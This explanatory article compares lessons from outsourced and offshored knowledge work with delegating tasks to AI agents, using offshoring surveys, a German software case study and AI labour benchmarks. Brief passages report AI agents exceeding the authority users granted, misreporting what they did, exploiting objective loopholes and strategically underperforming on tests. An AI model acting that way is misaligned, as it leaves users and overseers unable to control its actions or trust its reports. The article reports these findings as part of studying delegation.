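# Lessons from failed outsourcing for delegating knowledge work to AI agents

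## Outsourcing and delegation to AI agents

Outsourcing means paying an outside organisation to do work that the buyer did, or could do, itself. Since the 1990s firms have outsourced a great deal of knowledge work, which is work whose product is information, such as software, accounts, engineering drawings and legal research. Researchers have followed many of these projects and recorded why some cost more, or delivered less, than the buyer had planned. Firms now hand such work to AI agents too. These are language-model systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a file editor, a web browser and a command line. Some researchers and managers treat the experience of outsourcing as a guide to what will go wrong when firms delegate work to AI agents.

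### Clients, suppliers and contracts

The client is the person or organisation that hands over the work and bears the consequences. The supplier is the outside organisation that does the work. Many studies call the supplier a "vendor", and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses "provider" in its *Guidance on outsourcing* (2014). Under ISO's guidance, the supplier is responsible for performing the service, but the client remains accountable for it. For example, a bank whose outsourced payment system breaks down still has to answer to its depositors.

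Offshoring means moving work to another country. A German insurer that hires a software firm across the street is outsourcing but not offshoring. If the insurer opens its own development office in Pune, it is offshoring without outsourcing the work. Hiring an Indian software company is both. A foreign office that the firm owns, like the one in Pune, is called a captive unit. Captive units are useful for studying failure because the firm still has to explain its work to newcomers far away, but no separate company stands to profit from cutting corners.

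The comparison *ISO 37500* (2016) records several versions of the life cycle of an outsourced project, some from industry associations and some from academics. ISO's own version has four phases, from strategy to delivery. For knowledge work, five steps matter most. The client first writes a business case, which sets out the reasons to outsource, the expected costs and benefits, the rejected options and the main risks. It then chooses a supplier and signs a contract, often with measurable targets for the service. During knowledge transfer, the client's staff teach the supplier's team how the existing systems and processes work, until the team can do the job alone. During delivery, the supplier does the work, while a group on the client's side, which ISO calls the retained organisation, passes on requests and monitors performance. At acceptance, the client checks the finished work against the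 agreement and either approves it or lists defects to fix.

ISO warns that clients tend to underestimate the staff they need to monitor and steer a supplier, and so write overly optimistic business cases. Researchers use the term "hidden costs" for implementation costs that the client left out when making the decision.

The US government's purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), describe two common ways to price a contract. Under a fixed-price contract, the client pays an agreed sum regardless of the supplier's costs, so the supplier bears the risk of an overrun (FAR, *Fixed-Price Contracts*). This suits work that the client can specify in reasonably definite terms in advance. Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays for hours at agreed rates plus the actual cost of materials (FAR, *Time-and-materials contracts*, 2026). This type is for work whose extent or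 cost can't be estimated accurately in advance. It gives the supplier no profit incentive to work efficiently, so the client has to monitor how the supplier spends the hours. Under both contracts, the client needs some skill, either in describing the work or in supervising it.

### What an AI agent does with a day's work

Delegating a job to an AI agent is much less formal than outsourcing it. The client types a brief, often only a few sentences long, and gives the agent access to the files and accounts it needs. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) define delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task on the user's behalf. They point out that short briefs also give the agent considerable discretion over how to interpret the request, which actions to take and what to report at the end.

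Suppose a retailer asks an AI agent for a web page where customers can request refunds. The agent's language model first produces a plan. Then, in a loop, the model writes out an action, such as searching the code or running a program, and the surrounding software, known as the harness, carries it out and returns the result as text. The model uses each result to write the next action. For a larger job, the agent can pass pieces to sub-agents that work in parallel. The instructions for a coding agent in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) require it to plan before it delegates, do any urgent step itself if its next step depends on it, and give each sub-agent a separate set of files to change. Each sub-agent edits its own copy of the project and finishes by listing the files it changed. The main agent then combines the pieces, runs tests and corrects what fails.

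At the end, the retailer receives the changed files and a message summarising the work. Little in the process corresponds to weeks of knowledge transfer. The agent's only information about the retailer's business comes from the brief and any files, notes and messages it can open.

The same loop is used for office work. In September 2026, OpenAI described its model GPT-6 Astra as able to fill in online forms, update customer records, research a topic and draft the summary, analyse scientific data and test websites. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for the evaluation organisation METR on abilities relevant to AI research and development. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, they concluded in November that these abilities are improving rapidly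 and becoming harder to measure.

AI models still have trouble with ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at their own research group, Epoch AI, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the output by the standard for human work. In October the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. By November newer versions of both were out, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The sample is narrow because the tasks come from one small organisation, but they include gathering context, which most tests leave out.

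The word "agent" can mislead here because economists and software developers use it differently. In economics, an agent is anyone who acts on behalf of another party, the principal. Suppliers, lawyers and employees are all agents in this sense. The principal-agent problem arises when the agent's motives differ from the principal's, so that the agent may withhold information or put its own interest first. In software, an agent is a kind of program, and the term implies nothing about motives. Whether AI agents also create a principal-agent problem is an empirical question, and the shared name is not evidence that they do.

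### The argument from analogy

Appel (2025) argues in *Building with AI Is Outsourcing* that building with AI is a more modern form of outsourcing and therefore has the same classic problems, including dependency on the provider and the need to supervise it. LeadDev's *Is “agent-shoring” the end of software team offshoring?* (2026) describes some software workplaces that have already begun to recruit fewer offshore developers and use AI instead. Lexi Reese, whose company Lanai sells software for monitoring AI, told LeadDev that this was cheaper than traditional offshore work.

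Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Outsourced projects failed for reasons that researchers can identify.
2. Those reasons lie in the handing over of work, and not only in the people who received it.
3. Clients also hand work over to AI agents.
4. Clients should therefore expect the same failures with AI agents.

Researchers' explanations of why outsourcing projects fail need testing, because managers' complaints may not reveal the actual causes. A manager who looks back on a failed project may well blame the supplier when the problem was a vague brief.

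The case for applying lessons from outsourcing to AI agents depends mostly on the claim that the failures came from handing work over, not from something particular to human suppliers. If a project ran late because half of the supplier's trained team resigned for better pay, a client that uses AI agents could learn little from it, since agents do not resign. But some projects ran late because the client had never written down how its own discount rules worked, and that gap would defeat any newcomer, human or machine, who had only the brief. Real projects mix both kinds of problem, so the useful evidence comes from cases in which one of them was absent. If a failure also occurs in captive units, which the client owns, a supplier's wish to profit at the client's expense cannot be the whole explanation.

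Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow. A misunderstanding that ruins a two-year contract may do little harm when the client can look at a draft within the hour and ask for another. AI agents may also fail in ways that no supplier has. At best, the argument suggests which kinds of failure to look for. Estimating how often those failures happen and what they cost requires measuring AI agents directly.

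AI agents sometimes fail at delegated work for reasons other than lack of skill. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for cases in which an agent had not carried out a task the way the user expected. After excluding cases in which the agent simply could not solve the problem, they found 4,367 posts with at least one failure. They sorted the failures into 23 categories, such as exceeding the authority that the user had granted or misreporting what the agent had done. People post about problems more readily than about uneventful work, so these posts establish that such failures exist but cannot show how common they are.

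### Management ideas applied to AI agents

The most systematic attempt to apply organisational experience to AI comes from Google DeepMind. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) define intelligent delegation as "a sequence of decisions involving task allocation" that also includes a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability; clearly specified roles and boundaries; clear intent; and mechanisms for establishing trust between the parties, either of which may be a human or an AI. They argue that existing methods, which rely on simple rules of thumb, fall short of this definition.

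Tomašev and colleagues draw on several ideas from the study of organisations. One is the principal-agent problem, though most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda. A system can still exploit loopholes in the objective its developers gave it, and models in controlled experiments have strategically underperformed on tests. Another idea is span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. For AI, this becomes the number of agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They also discuss the authority gradient, a term from aviation for a gap in rank or experience so wide that it hinders communication. The senior person overestimates what the junior one knows and leaves things out of the request, or the junior one keeps quiet about a bad order. Tomašev and colleagues see a parallel in AI agents, which tend to comply with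 requests they ought to challenge.

They also use transaction cost economics, which explains why firms exist by comparing the costs of managing work internally with those of contracting it out. They expect AI to lower these costs for routine tasks that are easy to monitor. For high-stakes tasks, the expense of monitoring and assurance may make a human the cheaper choice.

Much of Tomašev and colleagues' practical advice depends on verifiability, meaning how difficult and expensive it is to check a result. Under contract-first decomposition, a client delegates a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely. Otherwise it keeps dividing the task until each piece fits an available check, such as an automated test. Small, predictable, low-stakes tasks can skip the full procedure, because the overhead would exceed the value of the work. Tomašev and colleagues argue for this design from the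 literature and report no trial in which the old organisational failures appeared among AI agents or the proposed remedies fixed them. It is also hard to see how anyone would divide a strategy memo into pieces that an automated test could check.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, are more confident that old lessons carry over. They expect that the most effective leaders of mixed teams may still be those who excel at the "timeworn principles of human management". They reason that AI agents, alone and in groups, often behave much like people, perhaps because developers model their design and training on human behaviour. They advise managers to delegate, iterate, share information, and measure and improve.

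Their main evidence is Anthropic's account of building Claude Research, a feature in which a lead agent divides searches among sub-agents. Each sub-agent needed a clear objective, a specified output format, guidance on tools, and boundaries; with vague instructions, the sub-agents could return results that were irrelevant or impossible to reconcile. Running them in parallel improved research speed by 90%. Anthropic also found that multi-agent systems were poorly suited to work in which every agent needs the same context or depends heavily on the others. There are real parallels with management here, but in Claude Research an AI model both assigns and carries out the work. A firm that has to explain its business to an agent is more like a client with a new supplier.

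In *Management as AI superpower*, Mollick (2026) describes asking executive MBA students at the University of Pennsylvania, few of whom had ever coded, to create a startup in four days with AI tools. He estimates that they got an order of magnitude further than earlier classes had in a semester, and he credits their experience in scoping problems, defining deliverables and recognising bad work. There was no comparison group, so the class does not show how much of their progress came from that experience and how much from the tools. Mollick also observes that the documents professions already use to hand over work, from software requirements to the Marines' written orders, work well as briefs for AI. A good brief covers the goal and the reason for it, the limits of the delegated authority, what a finished job looks like, and what to check before reporting back.

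Others accept the comparison with outsourcing only in part. Spinellis (2026), in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, points to the agents' speed and scale as differences. Mollick argues that managers used to delegate because talent was limited and expensive, whereas with AI the scarce thing is knowing what to ask for. *The GPU Is the New Bangalore*, a software developer's post, similarly lists what remains expensive once code is cheap: describing the problem precisely, dividing it into pieces that somebody can verify, and understanding what comes back. Programmers used to do much of this while they wrote the code.

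## Hidden costs and how often they arise

Hidden costs are the implementation costs that a client left out when deciding whether to outsource. Larsen, Manning and Pedersen (2013) point out in *Uncovering the hidden costs of offshoring* that these costs appear only after the decision, as a gap between what managers expected to spend and what they spent.

Suppose a firm runs its payroll software in-house for 100 a year, and a supplier offers to do the job for 60. The firm expects to save 40, but its staff then spend unbudgeted time worth 15 answering the supplier's questions and sorting out its mistakes. The real cost is 75 and the saving is 25. The hidden cost is only 15% of what the firm used to spend, but it removes more than a third of the expected saving.

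A hidden cost differs from a high price because the firm doesn't know about it before signing. If the supplier had quoted 75 and needed no help, the firm would have saved the same 25, but it would have known that in advance. A project with hidden costs can still succeed. Outsourcing the payroll software still saves money, and would do so until the unplanned effort reached 40. A project can also come in exactly on budget and fail because nobody can use the software.

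Hidden costs are hard to distinguish from bad luck in a single project, because a flood at the supplier's office or a jump in the exchange rate also creates costs that nobody planned for. Over many projects, good and bad luck should roughly cancel out, whereas costs that managers habitually forget always make the result worse than the estimate.

*Getting Offshoring Right* (Aron and Singh, 2005) describes a typical case at a large American company it calls Alpha Corp. In 2003, Alpha hired an Indian supplier to phone customers who seemed likely to leave and offer them fee waivers, upgrades and free financial products. The supplier's staff had little experience selling products such as loss-of-income insurance. When a customer asked for a different incentive, they often put the customer on hold and called Alpha's supervisors to ask what they could offer. Alpha paid for its supervisors' time,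 which didn't appear on the supplier's bill.

Client extra costs are the time and money that the client spends beyond the supplier's fee. They are hidden only if the client failed to plan for them. Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008) studied six German software projects and sorted client extra costs into those of specifying the work, transferring knowledge, controlling the supplier and coordinating with it.

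### How far savings fell short

Larsen and colleagues used surveys by the Offshoring Research Network, a group of scholars and organisations that has tracked the offshoring of services since 2004. Their sample covers 531 offshoring projects at 183 firms, 102 American and 81 European. IT services, call centres and engineering were the most common kinds of work. For each project, the firm reported its expected and achieved savings as percentages of total cost. The cost-estimation error is the difference between the two, which would be 15 percentage points for the payroll software.

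On average, savings fell 6.7 percentage points short of expectations. 52% of projects had no shortfall, 27% had one of 10 points or less, and about 21% had one of more than 10 points. Among the projects that fell short, the average shortfall works out to about 14 points, close to the payroll example.

| | All projects | Outside suppliers | Captive units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 531 | 278 | 253 |
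| Average shortfall (points) | 6.7 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Share more than 10 points short | 21% | 26% | 16% |

Projects with outside suppliers had the larger shortfall, but both groups achieved the same level of savings. The shortfalls differed because firms had expected significantly more from outside suppliers. Suppose one firm expects to save 33 by hiring a supplier, another expects to save 30 by opening its own unit abroad, and both save 25. Their shortfalls are 8 and 5. The gap between the two groups is therefore evidence that firms were more optimistic about suppliers, not that suppliers did worse work. A supplier competing for a contract has an obvious reason to encourage that optimism, though the survey can't show whether this happened.

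The figure for captive units is more relevant to the comparison with AI agents. Savings in these units fell short by 5.3 points on average, even though there was no supplier whose self-interest could explain the shortfall.

Larsen and colleagues then tested what predicted the size of the error. They measured task complexity using a separate survey in which suppliers rated each kind of service from 1 (not complex at all) to 5 (very complex). Across all projects, one extra point of complexity went with an error nearly 7 points larger. When analysed separately, task complexity strongly predicted the error with outside suppliers but had no statistically significant effect in captive units. They take this to mean that firms can plan for and manage complex tasks better inside their own organisation. In captive units, the error grew with the extent of the firm's whole offshoring operation, measured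 by its countries, services and employees.

With outside suppliers, the error was also larger for services that depended heavily on the client's own processes, and smaller for standardised services. Complexity increased the error less when the firm had offshored partly to redesign how the work was done. The full statistical model explains only 20% of the variation in the error with outside suppliers and 34% in captive units.

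The averages may be too low or too high. Managers reported their original expectations after they knew the result, and may have remembered those expectations as more modest than they were. Larsen and colleagues think this could make their estimate of hidden costs too low. They also dropped the projects in which savings beat expectations, because something other than hidden costs might explain the extra savings. Dropping them raised the average shortfall and made ordinary bad luck look like a systematic mistake. But luck alone should have produced roughly as many good surprises as bad ones, and they describe the dropped projects as few, while 253 of the remaining 531 fell short.

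*Towards a Multi-criteria Development Distribution Model* (2014) cites a survey in which nearly 40% of companies that outsourced reported unexpected additional costs, and nearly 50% needed more management time than expected. *Improving offshore communication by choosing the right coordination strategy* (Fabriek, van den Brand and colleagues, 2007) examined 19 completed software projects, each split between the Netherlands and either India, Romania or Malaysia. Most cost more and took longer than planned. The successful ones took less than six months and involved no more than three organisations. Two thirds of the projects came from one IT services company, Capgemini, so the sample is hardly representative.

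Underestimating the cost may also harm the work itself. *Failing to Estimate the Costs of Offshoring* (Larsen, 2016) found, in a survey of Danish and Swedish firms, that activities with larger cost-estimation errors performed worse after being offshored. Larsen's explanation is that managers shift attention and resources to the overrun and neglect running the activity. The link was weaker where firms had divided the work into parts with fixed interfaces, and stronger where the sites relied on constant communication. Some of the link may come from how performance was measured, because the measure includes cost reductions, and an activity that costs more than planned will tend to score badly on those.

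### The claim that half of offshored projects fail

A common claim is that half of all offshored projects fail. One prominent source is an article by Aron and Singh in *Harvard Business Review*. They wrote that, according to "several studies" they did not identify, half the organisations that moved processes offshore failed to get the financial benefits they had expected. They also cited two forecasts from early 2005, by the Boston Consulting Group and the technology research firm Gartner, that half the offshoring contracts North American companies had signed between 2001 and 2004 would fail to meet expectations.

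The figure was already in circulation by then. *Gartner: Half of Outsourcing Deals Disappoint* (Joyce, 2003) reports that in March 2003 Gartner presented a survey of executives and predicted that they would consider 50% of projects with outside service providers unsuccessful, mostly because the projects had not delivered the value they anticipated. The forecast was about outsourcing in general, including work that stayed in the country. E-Commerce Times soon made it sound worse by running it under a much blunter headline, *Half of Outsourced IT Projects Will Fail*. It is unclear whether Gartner's survey was among the studies that Aron and Singh had in mind.

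In all of these sources, "half" refers to projects that fell short of expectations. None of them reports that half the projects collapsed or lost money. The claim therefore fits quite well with the sample of Larsen and colleagues, in which 48% of projects saved less than expected. But that 48% would include a project that saved 35% when the firm had hoped for 40%, which few managers would call a failure.

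Failure rates also depend heavily on how failure is defined. Fabriek and colleagues first define a software project as unsuccessful if it misses its scope, quality, deadline or budget. They observe that almost every project misses at least one of these, and turn to a weighted formula that lets a good result on one offset a poor result on another. The same projects could have a failure rate close to 100% under the strict definition and a much lower one under the formula.

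### AI agents on freelance projects

The best evidence on whether clients would accept AI agents' work comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents on 240 real freelance projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architecture, product design, video, audio, games and data analysis. Each consists of the brief, the files needed to do the work, and a professional's finished version. The professionals on average took 28.9 hours and charged $633 per project, though half the projects cost $200 or less.

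Trained evaluators, rather than actual buyers, compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. They agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall below professional standards. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

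In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some of the rise comes from the test setup rather than the models, because for the mid-2026 tests the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its drafts.

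The agents' early failures were often crude. Across roughly 400 evaluations in 2025, Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. Some deliverables had several of these faults. One typical failure was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of the required eight minutes. By mid-2026 some faults were harder to spot. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

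These acceptance rates affect the cost of delegation, because a client pays for rejected work too. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project, while the freelancer charged $633. If the agent uses its whole budget, the client saves the $483 difference on each project where it accepts the work. When it rejects the work and hires the freelancer, it pays for both. At an acceptance rate of 15.8%, a client that always tries the agent first avoids the freelancer's fee on about one project in six, which saves $100 per project on average. After paying the agent's $150, it loses about $50 per project, even before counting the time spent checking. At an acceptance rate of 41.3%, it gains about $110 per project before counting that time.

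This calculation is rough because the $150 was a ceiling and agents may succeed mostly on the cheaper projects. In October 2025, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value. Fable 5.2 may also need a different budget. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) reports that at high effort the model performs well but is very expensive.

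Clients could avoid much of this loss if they knew in advance which projects an agent would complete, but the length of a job does little to predict this. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates on the index did not fall as projects took professionals longer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

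Relying on an AI model to predict acceptance can make the estimate worse. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models matched those of human evaluators. On newer models, it accepted far more projects than the human evaluators did: 17.9% compared with 6.25% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% compared with 8.33% for Opus 4.8. A client that used the judge to forecast savings would have expected more than twice as many usable projects as it got. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help a client choose between agents.

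Even the human verdicts leave out much of what made outsourcing expensive. Mazeika and colleagues checked that every brief and set of files contained enough information to finish the job, and excluded projects that required contact with the client or work in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not show that AI could take over whole professions. At Alpha Corp., the unplanned cost arose because the supplier's staff had to keep asking questions, but in the Remote Labor Index all such questions were answered before the agent started. A firm with less complete briefs should expect a lower acceptance rate, extra work for its own staff, or both.

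### More code, but how much faster?

In software development, we can compare the work AI does with the finished output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

A firm that forecast its savings from the amount of code would therefore have badly overestimated them. Before a release, somebody also has to decide what to build, review the changes, test them and fix what breaks. If those steps take as long as before, faster coding mostly means more code waiting to be reviewed and tested. The number of releases is an imperfect measure, since a release may contain more than it used to. But if releases had become much more valuable to users, downloads would probably have risen too.

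The best-known experiment on the gap between expected and actual time savings is now dated. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a 2025 study for METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues asked sixteen experienced developers to list 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and after finishing, they believed it had reduced it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI than without.

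These developers worked alongside AI tools rather than handing over whole jobs, so the trial isn't a direct test of delegation. Its most useful result here is that the developers still misjudged the time saving after they had done the work. This also calls for caution about the offshoring surveys, which rely on managers' own accounts of what they saved. Managers can at least check invoices and budgets, while few developers keep a record of how long a task would have taken without AI.

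The estimated slowdown is out of date. In a February 2026 update, METR estimated that developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR also thought they probably understated the time saved, because many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and AI likely helps most with those tasks. The update doesn't settle whether developers have become better at judging how much time AI saves them.

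## Misunderstanding and opportunism as causes of failure

A supplier can fail a client through opportunism, which means serving its own interest at the client's expense, for example by hiding facts or shirking. It can also fail the client through a coordination failure, in which the two misunderstand each other even though both want the work to succeed.

Suppose an insurer hires a software company to write a program that sends a letter to every active customer whose premium is about to rise, and some of those customers get no letter. The cause could be opportunism, if the company's testers found the fault but kept quiet because fixing it would reduce the profit. It could also be a coordination failure, if the program skipped customers who had paused their policies because the insurer counted them as active and the programmers did not. The insurer may be unable to tell from the result which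 of the two happened.

The insurer needs to know whether the supplier misunderstood the work or cheated, because the remedies differ. Penalties and audits discourage cheating, but they do not help programmers who sincerely believe they have done the job. A fuller explanation of the work helps those programmers but does not deter a dishonest supplier.

Researchers have paid far more attention to conflicts of interest than to misunderstandings. In *The Two Facets of Collaboration*, Gulati, Wohlgezogen and Zhelyazkov (2012) reviewed research on alliances between firms, such as joint ventures. Some studies report that alliances fail well over half the time, and the overwhelming majority of economic and sociological studies attributed these failures to the partners' conflicting interests. Gulati and colleagues argue that partners with perfectly matching interests would still have to divide the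 work and fit the pieces together, and could fail at that. They add that even a detailed contract can't spell out every expectation, so partners may understand the same agreement differently. One side may then accuse the other of shirking when both believe they are keeping their promises.

### Two theories of why outside work is expensive

Transaction cost economics gives opportunism the central role. Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008), in *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India*, set out the reasoning, following the economist Oliver Williamson. Every contract has gaps because nobody can foresee everything. These gaps would do no harm if both sides were completely trustworthy, but some suppliers will exploit them. A client can't reliably tell in advance which suppliers will, so it spends time and money on monitoring.

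The risk of opportunism is greatest when the work requires client-specific knowledge, meaning knowledge of one organisation's own processes and systems. A programmer who spends months learning a bank's in-house billing rules can't use that knowledge for any other customer. The supplier therefore has a reason to skimp on the learning, or to secretly move people the client is paying for onto another customer's project.

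Under the knowledge-based view of the firm, outsourcing knowledge work would be expensive even if every supplier were honest. Each organisation builds up its own knowledge, which colleagues can draw on easily but an outsider has to acquire before doing anything useful. The client can teach the supplier, or it can write instructions detailed enough to follow without understanding the reasons behind them. Both take up the client's time, and instructions work badly when the client's staff can't put what they know into words. The client also has to check the work closely, because a supplier may make mistakes out of ignorance.

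How much help a supplier needs depends on its ability to take in and use outside knowledge, known as its absorptive capacity. This ability comes largely from experience of related work.

Transaction cost economics and the knowledge-based view both predict that a client's extra costs will rise with client-specific knowledge, so observing this pattern doesn't show which theory is right. In transaction cost economics, the client monitors the supplier in case it cheats, which would be unnecessary if the supplier were trustworthy. In the knowledge-based view, the client monitors for misunderstandings, which can happen even with a trustworthy supplier.

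### Six software projects sent to India

Dibbern and colleagues tested these explanations at a large German financial services company, which they call FINANCE. They compared six software projects that FINANCE had given to Indian suppliers, three to develop new software and three to maintain existing software. All six were similar in size, started at around the same time and had supplier staff in both Germany and India. Two of FINANCE's senior managers helped the researchers choose the projects, so that at least two projects had high extra costs and at least two had relatively low ones.

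They held 27 interviews, most of them about two hours long, with project managers, team members, business staff and the suppliers' employees. From these they identified four kinds of client extra cost:

- **Specification and design:** working out what the software has to do and how to structure it.
- **Knowledge transfer:** teaching the supplier's staff about the client's business and systems.
- **Control:** making sure the supplier performs as the client wants, for example by checking a prototype or observing how the staff work.
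- **Coordination:** dividing up the work and linking the people on both sides who do it.

Coordination here is an activity that costs money. A coordination failure, which is a misunderstanding, can raise all four kinds of cost.

FINANCE had not consistently tracked the time its staff spent on any of this, so the extra costs stayed hidden even after it had paid them. A business manager on the WEBPORT project described working days of 14 to 16 hours that nobody took into account. The project manager of INTERCHANGE said of the original calculation that "nobody has paid attention to this business case ever again".

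Dibbern and colleagues had no records of hours, so they rated the costs as low, medium or high from what people told them. Two of the researchers rated each project independently and disagreed only twice. FINANCE's project managers later agreed with the ratings.

| Project | Client-specific knowledge | Knowledge transfer, specification and design | Coordination and control | Total extra costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
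| FRONTEND | High | High | Low to medium | High |
| CORPORATEPAY | High | Medium | High | High |
| INTERCHANGE | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium | Medium to high |
| SUBSIDPAY | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium | Medium to high |
| CORPACCESS | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| WEBPORT | Low to medium | Medium | Low to medium | Low to medium |

Total extra costs mostly rose with the need for client-specific knowledge. The pattern is weaker for coordination and control costs alone, which were fairly low for FRONTEND even though it needed the most client-specific knowledge.

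### Two expensive projects and a cheap one

FRONTEND was part of a project to rebuild FINANCE's current account system, its largest and most important piece of software. FINANCE wanted to merge two older systems into one, partly because it depended on a few key people who understood them. The old systems had grown over almost 30 years and contained business rules that the business department no longer knew about. The documentation was enormous but had gaps.

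FINANCE expected the supplier to work out the rules by running its own analysis tools on the old code. That failed, and the supplier's team came to depend heavily on FINANCE's staff. The business case had assumed that the supplier would do 60% of the work and FINANCE 40%. According to a business manager on the project, the supplier did 30% and FINANCE did 70%. If the total work stayed the same, FINANCE did 75% more than planned. Because the contract had a fixed price, the supplier's fee would not automatically have fallen to match its smaller share.

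FINANCE also hired two German consultants who had worked for it before. Its own staff took over part of the software design, and some of them flew to India to help with testing. They also repeated some of the technical work to judge whether the supplier's solution was right.

CORPORATEPAY was a new system for billing corporate customers for large payments, with features such as rebates and tiered prices. FINANCE made the supplier responsible for the functional specifications, which describe what the software should do. When FINANCE inspected them at the end of the specification phase, it found many gaps. It then took back the lead on everything except the programming, and sent its own programmers to India to look at the code and support the team. The project manager needed three more people in Germany to coordinate the work and said this could easily add 600,000 euros to the cost. Some of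 the teaching was also wasted, because a key member of the supplier's team learned a great deal and then left.

The two projects had similar problems, but FRONTEND's managers put most of their extra effort into teaching and design, while CORPORATEPAY's relied more on close supervision. This may be why FRONTEND's coordination and control costs look so low in the table.

Of the six projects, CORPACCESS had the lowest extra costs and was the only one without quality problems. The supplier maintained two applications that FINANCE's corporate customers used for electronic payments. Most of the work was standard technical jobs, such as installing new versions of the operating system or the database, and most of the processes could be documented.

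The supplier's project leader on CORPACCESS had already worked on another FINANCE project and knew how the company's applications depended on one another. A colleague who had also moved from another team had the knowledge the project lacked about the interfaces between these applications. Dibbern and colleagues credit this experience for CORPACCESS's low costs, which were even lower than those of WEBPORT, a web portal that needed less client-specific knowledge. FRONTEND's supplier had also worked for FINANCE before, but on very different projects, and that experience helped much less.

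CORPACCESS was also the only project in which FINANCE paid for time and materials, and the only one whose applications another company in Germany had maintained before. That earlier handover may have forced FINANCE to write down things that nobody had recorded for the other systems. Six projects are too few to separate these explanations.

### Willing suppliers who misunderstood

Dibbern and colleagues initially found no conclusive evidence that FINANCE's coordination and control costs were high because it was guarding against opportunism. FINANCE's staff described the suppliers' employees as highly motivated and willing to learn the company's systems, even on FRONTEND and CORPORATEPAY. But the software often fell short because the suppliers' developers did not understand the requirements or the business logic behind them. As a result, FINANCE spent much more time than expected looking for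 errors and checking that functions worked. This pattern fits the knowledge-based view better than transaction cost economics.

Much of the knowledge was hard to hand over. The project manager of INTERCHANGE, which maintained an old payments platform, estimated that 60% of the knowledge was on paper and the rest was in people's heads. Distance made the handover harder, because staff could explain a difficult point quickly with a sheet of paper in front of them but needed several rounds by phone and email. One member of the FRONTEND team thought that even next door was too far and that the two sides needed to sit in the same office.

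FINANCE often discovered misunderstandings late because the suppliers' staff seldom said that they had not understood. FRONTEND's project manager found that the only way to check the supplier's team's understanding was to have them present the material back. On WEBPORT, the supplier's staff rarely asked questions, and those they did ask showed that they had not understood how the web page worked, so FINANCE drew up a storyboard. On SUBSIDPAY, which maintained a heavily customised payments package, the supplier's team spent a long time on a document that turned out to be completely different from what FINANCE wanted. FINANCE told them to show partial results earlier.

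The German interviewees mostly attributed this silence to Indian working culture, which they saw as more deferential to hierarchy. That explanation needs caution because all six projects paired the same two countries, so Dibbern and colleagues had no other pairing to compare. They also warn that their own German background or education may have biased them. One supplier employee on CORPORATEPAY told them, "Culture is not a problem, never." Many of the suppliers' staff had also come straight from university, and new graduates in any country might hesitate to question an important customer.

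### Staffing practices that may count as opportunism

The clearest sign of opportunism was how the suppliers staffed the projects. FINANCE complained that many team members were inexperienced and that, on four of the six projects, they kept leaving. The supplier on SUBSIDPAY explained that experts typically start a project, build up a local team and then move on. The supplier on INTERCHANGE encouraged its employees to switch projects to gain experience. The supplier on FRONTEND said it needed some turnover to bring in fresh people, although its rate was only 7 to 8%, compared with an Indian average of about 30%.

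Each time somebody left, FINANCE had to teach a replacement the same material. The manager of INTERCHANGE ended up reading CVs and choosing almost every member of the supplier's team.

Dibbern and colleagues suggest that suppliers may be acting opportunistically if they don't disclose their staffing problems before signing. They consider it more serious for a supplier to move people to another customer without warning the client than for an employee to leave for a better job. Calling the employee opportunistic seems harsh, since changing jobs can hurt a client without anyone deceiving it.

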